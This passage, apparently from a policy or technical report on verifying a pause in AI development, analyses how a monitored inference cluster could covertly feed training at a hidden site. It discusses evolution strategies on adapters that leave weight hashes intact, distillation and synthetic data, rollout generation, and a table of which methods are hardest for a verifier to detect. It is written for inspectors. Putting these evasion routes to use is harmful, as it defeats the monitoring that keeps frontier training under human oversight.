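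The data leaving the cluster would be hard to explain as ordinary inference traffic. Between layers, DeepSeek-R1 represents each token by 7,168 numbers, called activations, which take up about 14 kilobytes at 16 bits each, compared with roughly two bytes for the token as text. A billion tokens of training text would produce about 14 terabytes, which would take a little over three hours to send at 10 gigabits per second. A trillion tokens would take more than four months. Chips inside a cluster often pass activations to one another while serving a large model, so the traffic looks unusual only where it leaves the cluster. Services that sell vectors representing text for use in search typically return one per passage, not one per token.

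### Estimating a gradient from scores

Zeroth-order methods avoid the backward pass altogether. They treat the model as a box that returns a score, change the weights slightly at random, and see whether the score goes up. In the two-sided version, software adds a list of random numbers ε, scaled by a small σ, to the weights and scores the model, then subtracts the same list and scores it again:

slope along ε = (score with +σε − score with −σε) / 2σ

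If the model solves 62 per cent of a set of problems with the noise added and 58 per cent with it subtracted, and σ is 0.001, the slope is 20, and the learner should move the weights some way along ε. Evolution strategies do this with a whole population of random changes. For N of them, the usual one-sided estimate is

estimated gradient = (1 / Nσ) × sum of (score × ε) over the population

The update moves the weights towards changes that scored well. In practice, the software first subtracts the population's average score, so the update also moves them away from changes that scored below average.

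Each ε is as long as the list of weights, but it doesn't have to be sent, because a random number generator produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, store only the seeds and regenerate the noise when they need it. A cluster could therefore evaluate 30 changed models and report 30 seeds and 30 scores, a few hundred bytes in all. To rebuild the entire update, the learner only has to generate random numbers and add them up. The same data is enough to bring another copy of the model up to date, so neither direction needs a large transfer.

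The way Qiu and colleagues change the weights would conflict with an attestation. Their software adds the noise to the stored weights, one layer at a time, and subtracts it after the evaluation. A hash taken between those two steps would not match, and rounding may prevent the subtraction from restoring every weight exactly.

A later method, EGGROLL, leaves the stored matrices alone during the evaluation. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, make each random change the product of two thin matrices, A and Bᵀ, as in an adapter. The chips then compute

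(W + σABᵀ)x = Wx + σA(Bᵀx)

and every member of the population shares the same W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank one, the change takes 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The method ran at up to 91 per cent of the speed of plain inference in large batches. Sarkar and colleagues attribute this to the same decomposition that vLLM, a widely used inference program, relies on to serve many adapters at once.

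Published versions of EGGROLL still change W between steps. After scoring, every worker rebuilds all the random changes from the seeds and adds their weighted average to its stored matrices, so an attestation covering those matrices would fail at the first update. The accumulated change also grows too large to store as an adapter. A step with 1,024 rank-one changes can add up to 1,024 to its rank, and after four such steps the accumulated change may take as much space as the full matrix. A prover who wants the hashes to match must keep a second copy of the model or limit the search to an adapter of fixed size, as some earlier experiments did for other reasons.

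### How well forward-only training works

One evaluation measures the slope in a single random direction, whereas a backward pass gives the slope for every weight at once. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate what this costs for one matrix with m rows and n columns, assuming that the score changes linearly over small distances:

expected squared error / squared length of the true gradient = (mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/r) / N

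where r is the rank of the changes and N the number of directions, each measured on both sides. The term with r adds only 0.098 per cent for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank one, so making the changes thin costs almost nothing. The term mn is the expensive one. With 30 directions, the squared error is about 560,000 times the squared length of the gradient.

Several groups have trained language models with populations of about 30, even though an estimate that noisy ought to be useless. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Evolution strategies beat GRPO and PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, on all seven. They raised the largest Llama model's score from 8.1 to 61.2 per cent, while the better GRPO setting reached 51.3 per cent.

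Some of evolution strategies' lead over GRPO probably reflects a weak GRPO baseline. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the test with two small models on four tasks and found GRPO ahead in seven of the eight combinations. For Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights on Countdown, Qiu and colleagues reported 37.3 per cent accuracy with evolution strategies and at most 14.8 with GRPO, while Abdi and colleagues got 53.0 and 56.4. Their GRPO run was almost four times as accurate as Qiu and colleagues' best, so it is hard to attribute the original gap to the method.

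In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) offer an explanation for why small populations work. Only a few directions in the space of weights matter for a given task, and the rest are nearly flat. Noise moves the weights randomly along the flat directions with little effect on the score, while the useful signal builds up. In their experiments with a 4-billion-weight model, 300 iterations of evolution strategies slightly outperformed GRPO on each of four tasks. When they trained the model on the four tasks in turn, with 100 iterations for each, evolution strategies moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did.

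The wandering may damage other abilities. Over the same sequence of four tasks, the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with evolution strategies but rose slightly with GRPO. Abdi and colleagues saw a similar decline on a different test. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes such losses to overfitting on small training sets rather than to the method itself. In its experiments, which gave both methods equal computation, other abilities were mostly preserved. However, evolution strategies also taught the models less, changing average accuracy on a single attempt by between −0.5 and +2.2 points, compared with gains of 0.9 to 5.2 points for GRPO. Evolution strategies did better when a model had 16 or 32 attempts at each problem, apparently because the model kept a wider range of approaches.

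The largest models in these experiments had 14 billion weights. Sarkar and colleagues raised one model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 13 to 30 per cent in 12 hours, using 32 chips on which GRPO would have run out of memory. Kaya and Hashemi then modified EGGROLL to need one evaluation per direction instead of two. In the same running time, their version brought another 14-billion-weight model to 79.1 per cent on school mathematics problems, compared with 71.2 per cent for the original method. Ba and colleagues found that larger models worked with smaller populations, which is encouraging for scaling the method up, but they tested only models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights.

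Training a model from scratch takes far more compute with forward passes alone. Sarkar and colleagues trained a tiny language model this way, with a population of about a million, and got a lower loss than a comparable model trained with backward passes at the same batch size, but used around 180 times the chip-hours. For now, forward-only training is a credible way to fine-tune a model of moderate size on tasks that software can score. None of the papers in this group shows it working on a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

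### Which variants look like inference

A verifier who can see which operations the chips run would notice a backward pass. It uses ordinary matrix multiplications, but it goes through the layers in reverse order and produces results the size of the weight matrices, which answering prompts never requires. A list of permitted operations could exclude backward passes with little disruption to honest operators, few of whom need gradients to serve customers.

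Memory use is a second sign of gradient computation. For a model with 80 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers, inference typically keeps about 0.3 megabytes of working data per token, while training that stores all the activations needs 20 megabytes or more. Developers can reduce this to about 1.3 megabytes by keeping one vector per layer and recomputing the rest, which takes roughly one extra forward pass. Training then needs about four times as much working data per token as inference, down from 60 or more, and a verifier who sees only total memory use could miss the difference.

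Forward-only methods show neither sign. Sarbakysh and Moskvin distinguish training from inference by the heavy traffic between copies of a model, which consists mostly of gradients. Forward-only methods also lack this traffic, because their workers exchange only scores.

| Work on the monitored cluster | Operations | Memory compared with inference | Where it differs visibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradients | Forward and backward passes | Stored activations, and a gradient as large as the model | Operations, memory and transfers |
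| Adapter gradients | Forward and backward passes | Stored activations, and a small gradient | Operations and memory; transfers are modest |
| Frozen lower layers | Forward passes that stop partway | No more than inference | Large volumes of activations leaving the cluster |
| Evolution strategies that change the stored weights | Forward passes | About the same | Weight hashes fail |
| Evolution strategies on an adapter over a fixed base | Forward passes with thin extra matrices | About the same, plus the adapters | Almost nowhere; the work resembles serving many customers' adapters |

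In the last case, the adapters are the verifier's best evidence, because each member of the population is used for one evaluation and then discarded. If the operator has to register adapters, a run with 30 new ones at every step would stand out. If the operator doesn't register them, the recorded outputs won't match a rerun on the declared model.

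## Recognising synthetic data and distillation for another model

A cluster with fixed weights is a poor source of gradients and can supply useful rollouts only for a while, because the model being trained soon diverges from the declared one. Distillation avoids this problem because a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model, which normally stays the same. If the declared model is the teacher, its outputs will pass a check that reruns the model, and the cluster doesn't need to receive new weights.

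Synthetic data is a broader term than distillation and covers any training material that a model has produced. It ranges from rewritten web pages to a teacher model's scores for single tokens in text the student model wrote.

### Text that one model writes for another

The simplest form of synthetic data is text for pre-training. One way to produce it is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites a document supplied in the prompt, perhaps as an encyclopaedia article or as questions and answers. *Kimi K2* (2025), by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports that a model trained ten times on the same passages answered 23.8 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly, while one trained once on each of ten different rephrasings answered 28.9 per cent. The facts come from the original documents, so the rewriting model doesn't need more factual knowledge than the model being trained. To a verifier,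 the requests resemble those of a customer who translates or summarises documents in bulk.

Some developers use much more synthetic data. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 14 billion weights whose training tokens were 40 per cent synthetic text and 15 per cent rewritten web pages. The model trained on the synthetic text, about 290 billion unique tokens, nearly 14 times over. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes pre-training on 36 trillion tokens, trillions of them synthetic.

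Worked solutions are a smaller, more concentrated kind of data. The procedure is the rejection sampling described earlier, except that the student can be an unrelated model of any size. The best-known case is from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek collected about 600,000 worked solutions, keeping only those with correct answers and readable text, and added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing. It then trained six smaller open models on these 800,000 examples by next-token prediction, without reinforcement learning.

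On a 2024 mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 per cent. The six students' scores ranged from 28.9 per cent, for a model with 1.5 billion weights, to 72.6 per cent, for one with 32 billion. DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-weight base model directly by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, but it scored only 47.0 per cent, so it improved more when trained on text from a fixed teacher. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, the whole collection would take up about 16 gigabytes as plain text, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

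### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Written text shows only the token that the software picked at each position. A student can also learn from the probabilities that the teacher computed for the whole vocabulary. The usual loss is the KL divergence, here between teacher and student at one position:

loss = sum over all tokens v of p(v) × log( p(v) / q(v) )

where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. The loss is zero when the two agree on every token. Take a vocabulary of three tokens, with teacher's probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and student's of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is then 0.7 × log 1.4 + 0.2 × log 0.67 + 0.1 × log 0.5, or about 0.085.

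The gradient of this loss with respect to the student's raw scores, the numbers that the software converts into probabilities, is q − p. Here it is −0.2, +0.1 and +0.1, so the update raises the first token's score and lowers the other two slightly. A student trained only on text treats the written token as if it had a probability of 1. If the software picked the first token, the gradient is −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2, and if it picked the second, the gradient is +0.5, −0.7 and +0.2. The average gradient over the teacher's choices is again exactly −0.2, +0.1 and +0.1.

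A student model can learn the same thing from text as from the probabilities, but with more noise. A prover with plenty of inference capacity can make up for missing probabilities by generating more text, so a rule that kept probabilities inside the cluster would slow the student's training but not prevent it. Text also works when the two models divide words into tokens differently, whereas comparing probabilities token by token requires a shared vocabulary.

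Google used a teacher model's probabilities on a large scale to train the models described in its *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Storing the probability of every possible token would have taken far too much space, so the training software sampled 256 tokens at each position, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, and the student learnt the probabilities of only those tokens.

### The student writes and the teacher scores

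A student that learns only from its teacher's writing has a weakness when it works alone. It has to continue its own text, including mistakes that the teacher would never have made and never showed it how to recover from. On-policy distillation deals with this by letting the student write. The teacher returns the probability it would have given to each token, as a reference model does, and the learner computes

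signal for a token = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.30 and the teacher gives it 0.02, the signal is −2.7 and the update makes that token much less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.45, the signal is +0.4. The negative of this signal, averaged over text that the student writes, is the KL divergence with the two models' roles swapped. Each token gets its own score, whereas the reinforcement learning described earlier gives a single score to a whole answer.

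Alibaba compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation on a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights. The model had already learnt from its teachers' text and solved 55.0 per cent of the problems from the same 2024 competition. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6 per cent and took 17,920 chip-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 per cent and took 1,800. This is one comparison on one small model, and the benefit depends on having a much better teacher, but a hidden site short of chips would gain most from this kind of saving.

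As with other scoring jobs, the hidden site still has to generate the text. For each token, the student needs eight operations per weight to generate it and learn from it, and a teacher ten times as large needs 20 operations per student weight to read it. The monitored cluster would then do 20 of every 28 operations, or 71 per cent. The exchange has to continue throughout the training run. A verifier might notice a customer that sends long texts and asks only for numbers in return, although companies that test models or rank search results do something similar.

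### How much data leaves the cluster for each token

The forms differ greatly in size. Suppose the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so a token's number fits in three bytes, and each probability takes two bytes. A list of the 20 most likely tokens and their probabilities then takes 20 × 5 = 100 bytes. A full list of probabilities needs no token numbers and takes 128,000 × 2 = 256,000 bytes.

| What leaves the cluster | Per token | Per billion tokens |
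|---|---|---|
| The teacher's text | About 4 bytes | 4 gigabytes |
| One probability for each token the student wrote | 2 bytes | 2 gigabytes |
| The 20 likeliest tokens with their probabilities | 100 bytes | 100 gigabytes |
| 256 tokens with their probabilities | 1,280 bytes | 1.3 terabytes |
| Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | 256,000 bytes | 256 terabytes |

Google trained its largest Gemma 3 model on 14 trillion tokens. At 1,280 bytes per token, the teacher's probabilities would take up about 18 petabytes, which is practical to move within a data centre but hardly practical to move between distant sites. A prover would more likely use probabilities only for small, valuable datasets. For the 4 billion tokens assumed above for R1's examples, the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position would take up 400 gigabytes.

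Some commercial services already return up to 20 alternatives per token to any customer who asks, so a short list of alternatives is weak evidence of distillation. A full list is stronger evidence because it has few legitimate uses outside the facility. Plain text is the most useful form for its size, but every customer receives it, so it doesn't distinguish training another model from ordinary use.

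### Campaigns against commercial services

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that other companies had used their models as teachers without permission. If the accounts are right, each provider's chips served someone else's training while its own models stayed the same, and an attestation that the weights on those chips were unchanged would have been true.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic reported much larger numbers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

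| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before late February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Before late February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
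| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

Alibaba's total is almost 190 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train the six models it distilled from R1. This somewhat overstates the campaign's scale, because one programming session can involve dozens of exchanges and the laboratories would have discarded some of the material. But even the smaller totals are large enough to matter for fine-tuning, and Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these laboratories collected. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges contain little about either subject. If that holds generally, a verifier can't judge the risk from the topics of the requests.

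The companies did more than copy Claude's answers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude mark answers against written criteria, as a reward model does in reinforcement learning. Zhipu had it write tasks and filter training data, according to the September account, and Xiaomi used it to produce material for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The outputs Anthropic describes (transcripts, scores and cleaned data) are all text.

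OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September 2026, describes attempts since early July to extract its models' reasoning, which the company normally hides from customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI counted 16,000 such requests from over 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and tied the core of the effort to people associated with Moonshot. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that OpenAI's wider count found more than 15,000 users with similar prompts. OpenAI did not know whether they all belonged to one group, and it gave no success rate. These numbers are small compared with Anthropic's and are evidence of an attempt more than of a finished dataset.

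Single prompts usually looked harmless. In February, Anthropic listed three signs that appear only across many prompts: very large volumes in a few subject areas, highly repetitive wording, and content of the kind most valuable for training. By September, repetitive wording had become a weaker sign. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed their own customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the answers for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Because real customers had written them, the requests were as varied as ordinary use. SenseTime, another Chinese company, reportedly bought transcripts from data vendors, in which case it would not have needed to send any requests to the cluster to train its model.

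These cases differ from a pause in two ways. First, Anthropic and OpenAI resisted distillation by banning accounts, hiding their models' reasoning and looking for the people responsible. A prover who wants to help the learner would do none of this and could also supply output probabilities. Second, the companies traced the campaigns through internet addresses, payment details and request records, which an operator holds but a verifier may never see. A cooperating cluster could therefore supply more than the exchanges taken from Anthropic suggest, and an outsider would find it harder to notice.

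### How far to trust the accusations

The accused companies and the Chinese government dispute much of this. China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including in the United States, Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry was responding to an advisory in which three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). DeepSeek had earlier said that its V3 model learnt from naturally occurring web data and that it had not intentionally used synthetic data from OpenAI, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*.

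The sharpest dispute is over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. A White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had distilled it from Anthropic's Fable model, and Moonshot denied that distillation was behind K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that outside researchers saw no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. This is some evidence of distillation, but K3 could also have picked up the habit from the web, which contains a lot of Claude's writing. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying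 GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, which covers newer allegations, notes that similar outputs alone don't prove that one company trained on another's.

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips, as Liu (2026) notes in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*. Outsiders can't check the counts without the logs. But the providers are well placed to know how many requests they answered, and the advisory gives some support to the general picture. Who the customers were is less certain than the traffic, and how much any one model gained is less certain still. A verifier can accept that commercial clusters produce training data for others without settling who copied whom, since Anthropic itself calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method and says leading laboratories routinely apply it to their own models.

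### Whether a student can pass its teacher

If a pause is meant to prevent models more capable than those already in service, a hidden student that approaches the declared model is less alarming than one that surpasses it. A student trained only to imitate its teacher is unlikely to surpass it. The KL loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so a perfect student would only match its teacher, and all six of R1's students stayed below R1. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Kratsios takes the same view of the Chinese models, saying that foreign actors can't replicate the full capabilities of the American originals.

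Filtering changes what the student imitates. If the teacher solves a problem in a quarter of its attempts and a program that checks answers removes every wrong one, the student trains only on correct solutions. A student that imitated them perfectly would solve the problem every time. The additional information comes from the checker, so the method works best where checking is easy and reliable, as in mathematics and programming. Filtering produces no training examples for problems the teacher never solves.

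An imperfect checker does the most harm on hard problems. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones. If the teacher is right 25 per cent of the time, 87 per cent of the accepted answers are correct, but this falls to 17 per cent if the teacher is right only 1 per cent of the time. The student would then learn mainly from wrong answers.

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote much of the synthetic data used to train Microsoft's Phi-4, but the student outscored its teacher on graduate-level science questions (56.1 per cent against 50.6) and competition mathematics (80.4 against 74.6). Microsoft attributes this to how it generated and selected the data. Phi-4 also learnt from web pages, books and code. GPT-4o remained ahead in other areas, particularly factual knowledge.

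A student can also outperform its teacher if it starts out more capable. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. With a training adjustment that reinforced the student's own confident answers, it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, far above its teacher but below what GPT-4 achieves with correct labels. GPT-4 already had the relevant knowledge, and the weak labels mostly specified the task. A prover with a strong base model at the hidden site could likewise fine-tune it on labels from a weaker declared model.

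Several teacher models can together cover more subjects than any one of them. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes training separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and programming, then training one model on the data they wrote. This student was more broadly capable than any of its teachers but slightly weaker than each specialist in its own field, a gap that reinforcement learning then closed. If American officials are right, the Chinese laboratories have done something similar with other companies' models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* says that the advisory describes DeepSeek as having targeted the American model families Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok.

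The student can therefore become more capable than the declared model, though the declared model limits how much of the student's improvement the cluster can supply. To learn tasks the teacher cannot do even occasionally, the student needs a checker, a second teacher or its own reinforcement learning, and much of that work happens at the hidden site.

### Training repeatedly on generated text

Another worry is that models trained on synthetic data get worse, and a verifier might hope that this makes the whole route unworkable. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on text from Wikipedia, trained a second model on the first one's output, and repeated the process with further models. Later models wrote increasingly poor and repetitive text.

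Suppose you fit a bell curve to 100 numbers, draw 100 new numbers from the curve, fit another curve to those, and repeat. In each round, the usual estimate of the variance, a measure of spread, is 1 per cent too small on average, so after 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, of the original. Rare values disappear first, and in language these would be unusual facts and turns of phrase.

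The decline depends on discarding the old data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original text in each round, the loss was minor. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) analysed a simple statistical model in which each generation trains on the original data plus everything generated since. The error never exceeded π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first generation's, whereas it grew without limit when the data was replaced each time. The paper's experiments with small language models showed the same contrast.

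A fixed-weight cluster rarely gets into this kind of chain. All its text comes from one declared model, so the student is a single generation away from that model, and the student's training data can include any amount of human writing. Lack of variety is still a problem, because a model asked for a million short stories tends to write the same few over and over. Developers counter this by putting a different document, topic or problem into each prompt, as Moonshot and Microsoft did, so a verifier should expect to see, among other things, a steady supply of varied source material going into the cluster.

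## Estimating how much training a fixed-weight cluster can support

An inspector who knows that a cluster could serve a hidden learner also has to judge how much the cluster would help. For reinforcement learning, this depends mainly on the size of the hidden site and on how much chip time it takes to produce a useful rollout compared with learning from it. For synthetic data, the size of the dataset matters more.

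### A scenario with 95 per cent of the chips monitored

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, has described how a developer might continue reinforcement learning under a pause. In his scenario, verifiers monitor 95 per cent of the developer's chips, and the developer keeps the other 5 per cent in secret data centres. The monitored chips generate and score rollouts, while the hidden chips compute gradients and update the model. The monitored chips receive new versions every few hours instead of every few minutes, and the hidden chips receive only a small selection of the rollouts. Clymer thinks training might then continue about as efficiently as before.

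He bases the 5 per cent on the record of intelligence agencies, whose estimates of hidden weapons such as tanks and warheads had a median error of about 15 per cent. He expects chips to be easier to count than missiles, but doubts that outsiders could tell whether a government had diverted 5 per cent of its computing power.

The scenario depends on several assumptions. The cluster has to run the learner's current model, because the declared model's rollouts would be useful for only part of a long run. This makes it an undeclared-model case. Every monitored chip has to be available, although a company with paying customers would need many of them to serve those customers. Generation also has to use 19 times as much chip time as learning, or some of the monitored chips would add nothing. The ratio in INTELLECT-2 was 4.5. Clymer makes up the difference by having the cluster generate far more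 rollouts than the hidden chips can process and keep only the best 5 per cent. He thinks the developer could keep only 1 per cent if checks on the outputs let no more than that out unnoticed. The scenario therefore also assumes that the model would learn much more from the selected rollouts than from ordinary ones.

### An upper limit on the speed-up

A simple bound shows where the 19 comes from. It is back-of-the-envelope arithmetic, not a published result. Suppose that learning from one useful rollout takes one unit of chip time and producing it takes k units, including the time spent on rollouts that nobody uses. A hidden learner working alone needs 1 + k units for each useful rollout. If a cluster elsewhere does all the generation, the learner needs only one unit, so it works 1 + k times as fast, and the cluster spends k times as much chip time as the learner. A cluster too small to do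 all the generation helps in proportion to its size:

speed-up = 1 + (capacity the cluster spends on rollouts / hidden site's capacity), up to a maximum of 1 + k

If a hidden site has 10,000 H100s and k = 4, a cluster that devotes 100 H100s to rollouts speeds up the site's training by 1 per cent, which an inspector could reasonably call trivial. Devoting 10,000 doubles the training speed, and devoting 40,000 raises it to the maximum of five times the original speed. More chips add no further speed unless the prover finds a use for more rollouts.

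The speed can also be expressed as a share of what all the chips, hidden and monitored, could achieve if they trained one model openly. This share equals the hidden share times 1 + k and can't exceed 100 per cent.

| Hidden share of all chips | k | Speed-up from outside generation | Share of all chips generating rollouts | Share of full-scale speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 5 times | 20% | 25% |
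| 5% | 19 | 20 times | 95% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 5 times | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 19 | 20 times | 1.9% | 2% |

A learner with 5 per cent of the chips therefore matches full-scale training only if k is at least 19, and one with 0.1 per cent only if k is at least 999. The bound favours the prover because it ignores transfer times and the harm from stale rollouts.

The formula also shows how strict a check on the cluster's spare time must be. If the check misses 5 per cent of the monitored chips, a learner with 5 per cent of all chips can still almost double its speed. A learner with 0.1 per cent could use missed chips with about 50 times its own capacity, enough to supply all the rollouts it could use at either value of k.

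### Generating more and keeping less

A prover with spare monitored chips would like to raise k by generating more rollouts for each one the learner uses. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) writes the total number of rollouts in a run as the number of prompts per update × rollouts per prompt × updates. A hidden learner that is already busy can't process more prompts or make more updates, so the prover has to discard any extra rollouts before they reach it. If generating a rollout takes as much compute as learning from it, which Clymer's figures imply, 95 per cent of the chips generate 19 rollouts for every one that the other 5 per cent can use. k is then 19, but training only gets faster if the chosen rollout improves the learner more than a random one would.

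For this, Clymer cites the experiment in *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (Xu, Savani and colleagues, 2025). The method generates n rollouts per prompt and trains on m of them, chosen so that their scores vary as much as possible. If answers score either 0 or 1, it picks half correct and half wrong answers, or as close to that as the rollouts allow. In six set-ups, with models of 3 to 7 billion weights, it reached ordinary GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times as fast as GRPO did.

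Xu and colleagues tested how far selection could go by varying n and m while training a 3-billion-weight model on school mathematics. Results were best at about n = 64 and got worse beyond 128. Part of this decline came from the time taken to generate more rollouts, because a single chip did both the generating and the learning, and they measured progress against running time. A prover with a separate cluster wouldn't have that problem. Reducing m did little harm until it fell to about 4, or one rollout in 16, which is where Clymer sees performance starting to fall. Xu and colleagues still call that ratio viable, though they recommend keeping between a quarter and a half of the rollouts.

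Keeping only the highest-scoring rollouts worked worse than keeping a mixture. Suppose 8 of 64 answers are correct. If the learner keeps only those eight, every advantage is zero. If it also keeps eight wrong answers, the correct ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. *GRPODropout* (2026) reports a related effect in models of three sizes, which trained better when the learner dropped some correct answers they were already likely to produce. "The best 1 per cent" in Clymer's scenario would therefore have to mean the most informative rollouts, including some failures.

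Harder problems justify discarding more answers. If the model solves a problem with probability p, below one half, collecting m/2 correct answers takes m/(2p) attempts on average, or 1/(2p) attempts for each of the m answers kept. That is 2 attempts when the model succeeds a quarter of the time, 10 when it succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and 19 when it succeeds once in 38 attempts. Keeping only 1 per cent would make sense for problems it solves once in 200 attempts. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) describes an easy arithmetic question for which two to four attempts already include both right and wrong answers, so further attempts are wasted. It also describes a harder question whose first correct answer comes on the tenth attempt, so the model learns nothing from a fixed group of eight.

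Experiments on group size are consistent with this, although the learner generally trained on every rollout. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found final accuracies of 15.6, 15.3 and 15.4 per cent on a coding benchmark with 8, 12 and 16 rollouts per prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes work in which two rollouts matched or beat 16 on most reasoning benchmarks. In contrast, *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4 to 32 with 7-billion-weight models and found that the largest group gave the lowest loss for the same number of unique samples. The best group size grew with the computing budget.

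These results make a k of 19 plausible for difficult tasks but not for ordinary ones. Evidence for keeping one rollout in 100 is missing. Xu and colleagues used problems from mathematics and multiple-choice chemistry, where a program can check the answer. Frontier models now also learn from tasks that take hours and have no simple answer, and none of these experiments tests extreme selection on such tasks. The experiments also do not separate the effect of a high discard ratio from that of having only four rollouts left to compare. A cluster that generated 6,400 rollouts for a prompt and kept 64 would discard 99 per cent and still have a large group to compare.

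### How long a dataset takes to write

Synthetic data needs no continuing exchange, so an inspector can estimate the contribution from the number of tokens. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design for limiting what inference clusters can do, estimates that one rack of 72 recent NVIDIA chips generates about 100,000 tokens a second when serving a model with 6 trillion weights. The estimate assumes about 90 forward passes a second and at least 1,000 requests in parallel. It comes from an AI research tool's analysis, not measurement, so real racks may be slower. A rack would generate tokens faster with a smaller model.

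| Dataset | Tokens | One rack | 100 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 800,000 examples from R1, at an assumed 5,000 tokens each | 4 billion | 11 hours | 7 minutes |
| Phi-4's synthetic text | 290 billion | 34 days | 8 hours |
| A trillion tokens | 1 trillion | 116 days | 28 hours |
| As much text as a large pre-training run uses | 40 trillion | 12.7 years | 46 days |

Filtering adds to these times. If the cluster writes 20 answers for each one it keeps, a rack needs about nine days to produce the R1-sized dataset. Reading is faster than writing, and Lucid estimates its speed at up to 450,000 tokens a second. At that rate, a teacher could score a trillion tokens of a student's text in 26 days.

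A small hidden site can quickly train a model on a dataset of this kind. One pass over 4 billion tokens with a 32-billion-weight student takes about 8 × 10^20 operations (six per weight per token). The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unregistered could do this in about 14 hours at the speed the draft assumes. The total is less than a tenth of the 10^22 operations at which the draft begins to require monitoring. A trillion tokens would take the same chips about 140 days and would exceed the draft's limit for post-training. An inspector therefore can't dismiss a cluster's help with a small, valuable dataset just because the work would occupy only one rack for a few days.

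### How much computing power might be hidden

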